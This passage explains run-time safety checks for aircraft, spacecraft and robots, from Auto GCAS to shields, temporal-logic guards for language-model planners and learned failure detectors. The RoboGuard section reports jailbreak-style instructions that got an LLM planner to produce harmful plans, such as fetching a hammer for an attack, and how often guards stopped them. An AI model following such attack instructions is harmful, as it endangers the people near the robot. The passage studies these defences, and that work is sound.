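The US Air Force faced this choice with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) reports that his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

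The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then hands back control. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the designers' three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger, for example by exceeding their physical limits.
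2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions comes last because a fighter pilot often flies towards the ground on purpose. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that an attacking aircraft is descending at 200 m/s and its pull-up produces a steady upward acceleration of 40 m/s². It loses $200^2/(2 \times 40) = 500$ m before it stops descending, so a pilot who plans to start the pull-up at 600 m is safe. If the system adds a 50 m buffer for errors in the map and the aircraft's position, it triggers at 550 m, and the pilot never notices it because the pull-up has already begun. With a 150 m buffer, it takes over at 650 m and spoils the attack.

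Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied what made test pilots accept Auto GCAS. The pilots' trust depended partly on the algorithm avoiding nuisance activations and on recoveries resembling what a pilot would do. Training that demonstrated the system's reliability also helped. A protective system works only while it is on, and pilots who don't trust it may switch it off if they can.

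In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the formula for clean runs would put the failure rate below about 0.2%. The aircraft have had the system since 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

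Flying into the ground causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those deaths, or nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

The laboratory reports the number of saves but not the number of needless recoveries. The record is therefore strong evidence that Auto GCAS prevents crashes, but the evidence that it rarely interferes comes mainly from pilots' accounts. Missing data also held the programme back earlier. The system worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. When a pilot physician, Pete Mapes, reviewed the case in 2003, he found that the data didn't include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. His new analysis helped to get the system installed.

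### Why stopping is not always safe

Auto GCAS has a good fallback because there is usually empty air above the aircraft. Many robots on the ground can stop, and a drone that can hover can land. A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in a repeated circle, which is safe only while the fuel lasts.

Stopping does not always keep a spacecraft safe. Suppose one spacecraft is inspecting another in a circular orbit and cancels all its speed relative to the target. It stays in place if it is directly ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit, but if it is slightly higher or lower, it starts to drift and could eventually hit the target. Hobbs and colleagues describe another safe option, an ellipse around the target, twice as long as it is wide, that the spacecraft can follow without using its engine. The ellipse must be wide enough to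 keep the spacecraft at least the minimum distance from the target at every point.

A factory robot arm that stops halfway through a lift may leave a heavy part hanging over somebody. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to end each action early, then withdraw the robot's permission to act at random moments and compare what it does with the approved procedure. This tests many more situations than pressing the emergency stop while the robot is idle.

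Proofs about fallbacks, like SOTER's and VeriPhy's, apply only while the robot behaves as the model predicts. Methods that simulate the fallback during the mission have a further weakness, because they check the path only at certain points. At 10 m/s, a check every 0.1 seconds leaves 1 m between points, so it can miss a power line. Hobbs and colleagues consider such approximations good enough for most practical purposes, and say that engineers can use shorter steps or add a calculated buffer.

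### Whether the rule itself is right

Verified code will enforce a rule even if the rule is unsafe. Suppose an engineer gives LeanSafeHRC a stopping distance of 0.5 m for an arm that takes half a second to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time and can reach the arm while it is still moving. Both of Rashid's theorems would still be true. Rashid leaves the engineer to validate the limits for each robot.

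Tools can find some mistakes in rules. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues extended Lola, a language for writing monitors, so that engineers can state what they assume about the monitor's inputs and what they expect of its output. A solver then checks whether the expectations follow from the rule and the assumptions. The researchers found safety-critical errors when they applied this to rules for aircraft systems, according to the paper's 2022 journal version. Some were wrong default values. A monitor uses a default value when it needs an earlier reading that doesn't exist yet.

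A drone could have the same problem. Suppose a rule raises an alarm if the charge falls by more than 5 Wh between readings, and uses a full 60 Wh as the default for the missing value before the first reading. If the drone starts with 50 Wh, the rule would raise a false alarm at once. With a default of zero, the rule would not raise a false alarm at the start, but it would miss a real drop before the first reading.

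The solver can show that a rule meets the stated expectations, but it can't find missing ones, such as leaving enough energy to land. Engineers have to find those by studying accidents, testing the robot in the field and asking people who know the job.

### What standards and the law require

Testing alone can't establish the reliability that aviation requires. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one failure per billion flight hours for the most serious failures of passenger aircraft. By the formula for failure-free runs, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Run-time assurance makes the task more manageable because engineers can concentrate their evidence on a few simple components.

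ASTM F3269 is an aviation industry standard for doing this. Its 2021 edition describes an arrangement like Simplex, in which a safety monitor can switch from a complex function to one or more recovery functions. Developers must define the safe boundaries and show that the system covers them. They must also develop the monitor, switch and recovery functions as rigorously as a safety assessment requires, though they can develop the complex function less rigorously. The standard therefore addresses all five needs in some form, but developers still have to supply the energy model and wind limits for a particular drone.

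ISO 10218, revised in February 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the complete installation that includes it. The new edition is more explicit about which safety functions a robot needs, such as limiting its speed or stopping it, and how reliable each must be. A common requirement is "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. That figure describes how often the safety function breaks down, so a function with the wrong stopping distance could meet it and still let the arm hit someone.

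The revised ISO 10218 also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including how to calculate a safe separation distance and how much contact force is acceptable. An engineer could use this guidance to choose the limits for a monitor like LeanSafeHRC. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover drones.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, faults in a control system's hardware, software or logic must not lead to dangerous situations, and the system must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine's own learning may change the settings in a way that creates a hazard.

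The regulation also requires certain autonomous machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, which lets investigators study those decisions after an accident. A human supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely or move it to a safe position. Moving it matters where stopping on the spot would be dangerous. If a safety function relies on machine learning that can change its own behaviour, an independent body has to assess it before the manufacturer can sell the product.

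## When the planner or controller is a learned model

The command gate at the mast blocks an inspection that the battery can't cover, whether the command comes from handwritten code, a neural network or a person. Supporters of run-time checks therefore expect them to work unchanged on learned models, and to matter more as robots rely on such models. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* lists the weaknesses that make outside protection necessary. A learned *policy*, the trained network that chooses a robot's next action, is hard to interpret, often performs badly in situations unlike its training data, and can fail on deliberately altered inputs.

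Others doubt that engineers can write all the constraints. The gate can test a number from a battery gauge, but a household or hospital robot should also avoid handing a knife to a toddler, blocking a fire exit or reading out a diagnosis in front of visitors. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out that safety for such robots increasingly depends on context, which makes it harder to define and enforce.

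### Shielding a learned policy

A *shield* blocks a policy's unsafe choices by looking them up in a table that engineers compute in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error and so tries actions that nobody has vetted. The engineers supply a safety rule in temporal logic and a coarse model of what the environment might do. An algorithm treats the robot and its environment as opponents in a game, as TuLiP does, and finds every state from which the robot can obey the rule forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

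In one example, a policy controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions during training, the engineers have to decide whether to penalize the policy for its unsafe choice or give it the reward from the replacement action. Either way, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

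### A grid with a fuel counter

Suppose a learned policy flies a small drone over a grid of nine cells, with a charger in the south-west corner. Hovering for one step uses 1 unit of fuel, and so does a move north, south or east. A move west, against the wind, uses 2. Working outwards from the charger gives the least fuel that the drone needs to get home from each cell:

| | West | Middle | East |
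|---|---|---|---|
| North row | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Middle row | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| South row | 0 (charger) | 2 | 4 |

Let $f$ be the fuel counter, $c(s,a)$ the fuel that action $a$ uses in cell $s$, and $n(s')$ the fuel needed to get home from the next cell, $s'$. The shield allows the action if

$$f \ge c(s,a) + n(s')$$

In the centre cell with 5 units left, the drone has these options:

| Action | Fuel used | Needed afterwards | Threshold | Allowed with 5 units |
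|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 5 | 6 | No |
| North | 1 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Hover | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| South | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| West | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

After any allowed action, the drone still has at least the $n(s')$ units of fuel it needs to get home. The first step of the route home that uses the least fuel is then allowed too, because its threshold is exactly $n(s')$. By induction, the drone never runs out of fuel away from the charger. As with Simplex, the proof makes no assumptions about the policy.

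*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) computes thresholds like these for robots that may be unsure where they are. The shield allows an action only if the robot has enough fuel wherever it might be. It also blocks actions after which the robot could no longer be sure of reaching its goal safely. If the drone's gauge could be off by 1 unit, the shield would treat a reading of 5 as 4 and block the move north as well.

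Because the table stores thresholds, it doesn't need a separate entry for each fuel level. The grid needs only 33 numbers, one for each action in each cell, however large the tank is. Uncertainty about position takes more storage, because nine cells form 511 possible sets of places where the drone might be.

Like the energy filter's guarantee, the proof depends on the assumed fuel use. If a move west really uses 3 units, a drone in the centre with 3 units left can't get home by any route, although the table still allows it to set off.

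For some environments, nobody has a model good enough to compute the table. The shield in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts each action's future cost from experience and steers the policy away from actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. *ProSh* (2025) proves that a policy with a learned shield stays within its budget except for a small overrun that depends on the accuracy of the estimates. On the grid, if the shield underestimated the units needed from the cell to the east by 1, it would let the drone move there with 5 units left, and the drone would arrive with 4 when it needed 5.

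Sometimes no available action is certain to be safe. For this case, Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that block an action if the robot's probability of staying safe after it is too low. They also describe shields that avoid an enormous precomputed table by calculating only the next few steps while the robot works. But this calculation has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits robots that can safely wait for an answer.

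### Guards for language-model planners

A language model can plan household tasks by writing a list of actions, such as "walk to kitchen, open fridge". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard for such planners. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. The software turns the formulas into an automaton, like the one in Schneider's work on enforcement, and tests each action before the robot takes it. The guard blocks any action that would break a rule and sends the planner an explanation so that it can try something else.

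The guard can also enforce a rule that has no deadline, such as "close the fridge if you have opened it". The planner has to signal when it has finished, and the guard rejects that signal while the fridge is open.

Yang and colleagues tested the guard on simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other also covered objects.

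| Planner | Room rules: safe | Room rules: task done | Object rules: safe | Object rules: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in its instructions | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Guard, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Guard, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Even when the planner was told the rules, 44% of runs were unsafe. The planner was GPT-4, and current models would probably do better, but the guard's protection depends on the formulas, not on how well the planner follows rules. Mistranslated formulas account for the difference between the last two rows. The guard also read the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator, so the 100% shows that the automaton works when both the formulas and the object data are correct.

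On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, every run with the guard was safe, compared with 34% of runs when the planner had the rules only in its instructions. Here too, the researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. When the rules contradicted the robot's task, the guard made it abandon the task, while the unguarded planners broke the rules.

Experts can check a fixed list of rules, but they can't anticipate every room the robot will enter. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues built, writes new constraints for each scene. Engineers give it general rules, such as respecting privacy, not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. The robot maintains a map of places and objects. A second language model takes the rules and the map, reasons step by step, and writes temporal-logic constraints, such as never entering a particular construction area. This model doesn't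 receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't influence it directly. RoboGuard then uses an automaton to check the proposed plan against the constraints, and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with instructions designed to make the planner misbehave. In simulation, the most effective ones produced harmful plans 92.3% of the time without the guard and 2.3% with it. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state and the robot's map. The guard allowed all the safe tasks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

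On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe tasks. Ten tasks are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of 26% on the false-alarm rate. The 35 harmful requests were five wordings each of seven behaviours, so they are weaker evidence than 35 independent tests.

### What is guaranteed when a language model writes the constraints

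Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan RoboGuard outputs satisfies the generated constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The failures in their tests came from missing or unsuitable constraints. In some tests, the guard had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. If its language model misses this, it writes no constraint about the hammer, and a plan to fetch it for an attack passes. The proof does not cover how RoboGuard generates constraints from the scene, and only test results support that step.

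The same limit applies when a planner builds its plan from a translated instruction. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a planner given a mistranslated instruction will faithfully pursue the wrong task. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes correctness as relative to the translated specification, the mapping from its words to real objects, and the model of the actions.

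A correct constraint can miss a violation if the plan leaves out the relevant event. A plan may contain only "go to the hall", while the navigation software's route to the hall runs through a construction area. Checking the plan against a rule that forbids entering that area finds no violation, because entering it is not a step in the plan. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on 14 cases, some of which had this problem. Five cases produced no verdict because of errors in how the software handled the actions. In the other nine, RoboGuard accepted all five safe plans and two of the four unsafe ones.

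GARV expands each action into every route that the navigation software might take and searches them for a violation. If the robot can be made to follow a chosen route, GARV also looks for the most efficient safe one. Its guarantee holds only if the map is right and the list of possible routes is complete. The researchers haven't yet tested it on a physical robot.

Another approach is to reject doubtful translations. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each formula back into English and judge whether it still matches the instruction. The software also repeats the original translation several times and checks how often the formulas agree. It then accepts or withholds the formula, using a threshold set by a method related to conformal prediction.

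Suppose engineers have 99 past instructions with known correct formulas and accept a 5% risk. The software may then choose a threshold that would have let through at most four wrong formulas. If new instructions resemble the old ones, the software will accept a wrong formula for at most 5% of all instructions on average. Because that share is measured against all instructions, including those the software rejects, a quarter of the formulas it accepts could be wrong if it accepts only 20% of instructions.

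Wang and colleagues' two signals can also be weak. In tests with one logic, ranking translations by either signal alone placed a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends treating language models as assistants whose formulas other software must check. That software checks, among other things, whether a formula is well formed, whether any behaviour can satisfy it, and whether it traces back to a stated requirement. These checks are better at finding faulty formulas than at finding hazards nobody thought of.

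Some guards add rules from experience. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes one in which a critic reviews completed runs and turns unsafe behaviour into new constraints. The system also removes rules that trigger too often. This reduces false alarms, but it could also remove a rule that triggers often because the planner keeps proposing something dangerous.

### Rules about meaning

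Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, builds its formulas from statements of the form

$$\mu(s) \ge c$$

where $\mu$ calculates a number from the robot's state $s$, and $c$ is a threshold. For the battery, $\mu$ is the charge. For "do not disturb a resting patient", somebody has to supply a $\mu$ that measures whether a patient is resting, and in practice it will probably be the output of another learned model.

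The formula is still exact, but its answer can be wrong if that output is wrong. If the model recognises 98% of resting patients, a perfectly verified gate will still fail to protect one in fifty. A more cautious model would miss fewer resting patients but raise more false alarms, as with the drone's battery gauge. The model's errors are harder to measure than the gauge's, because engineers can test a gauge against a better instrument, while two nurses may disagree about whether a patient is resting.

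Run-time checks on energy, speed and distance therefore work unchanged when the planner is a learned model. But checking a constraint that depends on meaning requires another learned model, which has the same kinds of weakness as the planner.

Engineers can at least keep constraints on measured quantities separate from constraints on which tasks are appropriate. In *EvoPlan* (2026), formulas over measured quantities apply after something else has judged the task appropriate. If a hospital robot wrongly decides to take a tray to a patient who shouldn't eat, the formulas can still keep it from hitting anybody on the way, but they won't stop the delivery.

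*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also recommends that perception software report "unknown" when it can't interpret a scene reliably. A gate could then reject the action, as VeriPhy does when rounding leaves a comparison undecided. In a cluttered home, the gate might reject many of the robot's actions.

### Filters for vision-language-action policies

A *vision-language-action policy* turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. If it does not write out a plan, a guard like RoboGuard has nothing to test, but a safety filter can still correct the movements.

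Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a safety filter to one such policy, using a control barrier function computed from camera data. The filter protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. In simulation, the share of collision-free runs rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. The policy needed no retraining, and the filter ran in real time on a real arm among moving obstacles and people. These results strongly support the black-box view. But nearly 9% of the simulated runs still ended in a collision, so a barrier function's proof of safety doesn't carry over to the whole system.

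A filter must also know which object the robot is supposed to touch, because it would otherwise keep the gripper away from everything. Some filters use a separate vision-language model to identify the object, but according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), this is too slow to repeat while the robot moves. The paper's filter instead identifies the target from the policy's own attention, the part of the network that weighs different areas of the image, and treats everything else as an obstacle. It can therefore keep up as the scene changes. However, it needs access to the policy's internals, and if the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter will treat that object as the target and let the gripper approach it.

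*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that a filter's corrections can also push the robot into situations that the policy's training demonstrations didn't cover. Its remedy is to train the policy on more varied demonstrations. If the policy isn't retrained this way, adding a filter may keep the robot safe but make it worse at its task.

### Learned failure detectors

Some failures, such as a missed grasp or a dropped part, are hard to describe in a formula but easy to see. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to recognise them. They trained it first on 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, then on up to 100 runs in which people had labelled the stages and failures. While the robot works, the monitor uses only the instruction and recent camera images to estimate which stage the task has reached, whether something has gone wrong and whether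 the task is complete. If it detects a failure, other software starts a prepared recovery.

| | Packing reels, real robot | Sorting tools, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| False alarms that triggered a recovery | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 35 | 39 |

These are good results for a monitor that needs so few labelled runs, but they come from a small number of trials. With 95% confidence, the monitor could miss up to 38% of failures in reel packing, and up to 7% of trials could contain a false alarm. At a rate of 7%, a robot doing 200 tasks a day would interrupt 14 of them because of false alarms.

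Ajith and colleagues don't report how much warning the monitor gives. Each estimate takes about 0.2 seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 cm. This is fast enough to detect a dropped reel, but may be too slow to protect someone's hand.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) evaluates monitors by their false-positive rate and detection time. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. Detection time is the average time until the alarm, counting only failed runs that the monitor detects. A monitor could therefore score well on detection time by catching a few obvious failures early and missing the rest. For safety, a more useful measure would be the time between the alarm and the point when failure can no longer be avoided.

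A monitor that predicts what an action will do can warn of a failure before the robot moves. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for failures already visible with a model that forecasts the result of the action the policy has just proposed. This resembles Winfield's consequence engine, with a learned model in place of the simulator. The forecast can be wrong in situations unlike the training data.

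The evidence for these detectors comes from tests, whereas the grid shield has a proof that covers every policy and every path through the grid, as long as the fuel costs are right. Detecting 15 out of 18 failures is evidence about one task in one workcell, with the failures that happened to occur there. Conformal prediction, which Ajith and colleagues suggest as future work, could turn such results into a stated error rate, but the rate would apply only while conditions stayed the same.

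Software updates can change those conditions. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a simulated robot arm through six rounds of skill upgrades. When they installed each new version directly, 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With checks before and after installation, no activations were unsafe, but the arm completed 67.4% of tasks instead of 72.9%. One check ran each new version alongside the old one without letting the new one control the arm, and this exposed problems that isolated tests had missed. After an update to the drone's policy, the grid shield would need no new proof, but engineers would have to measure a failure detector's error rates again.
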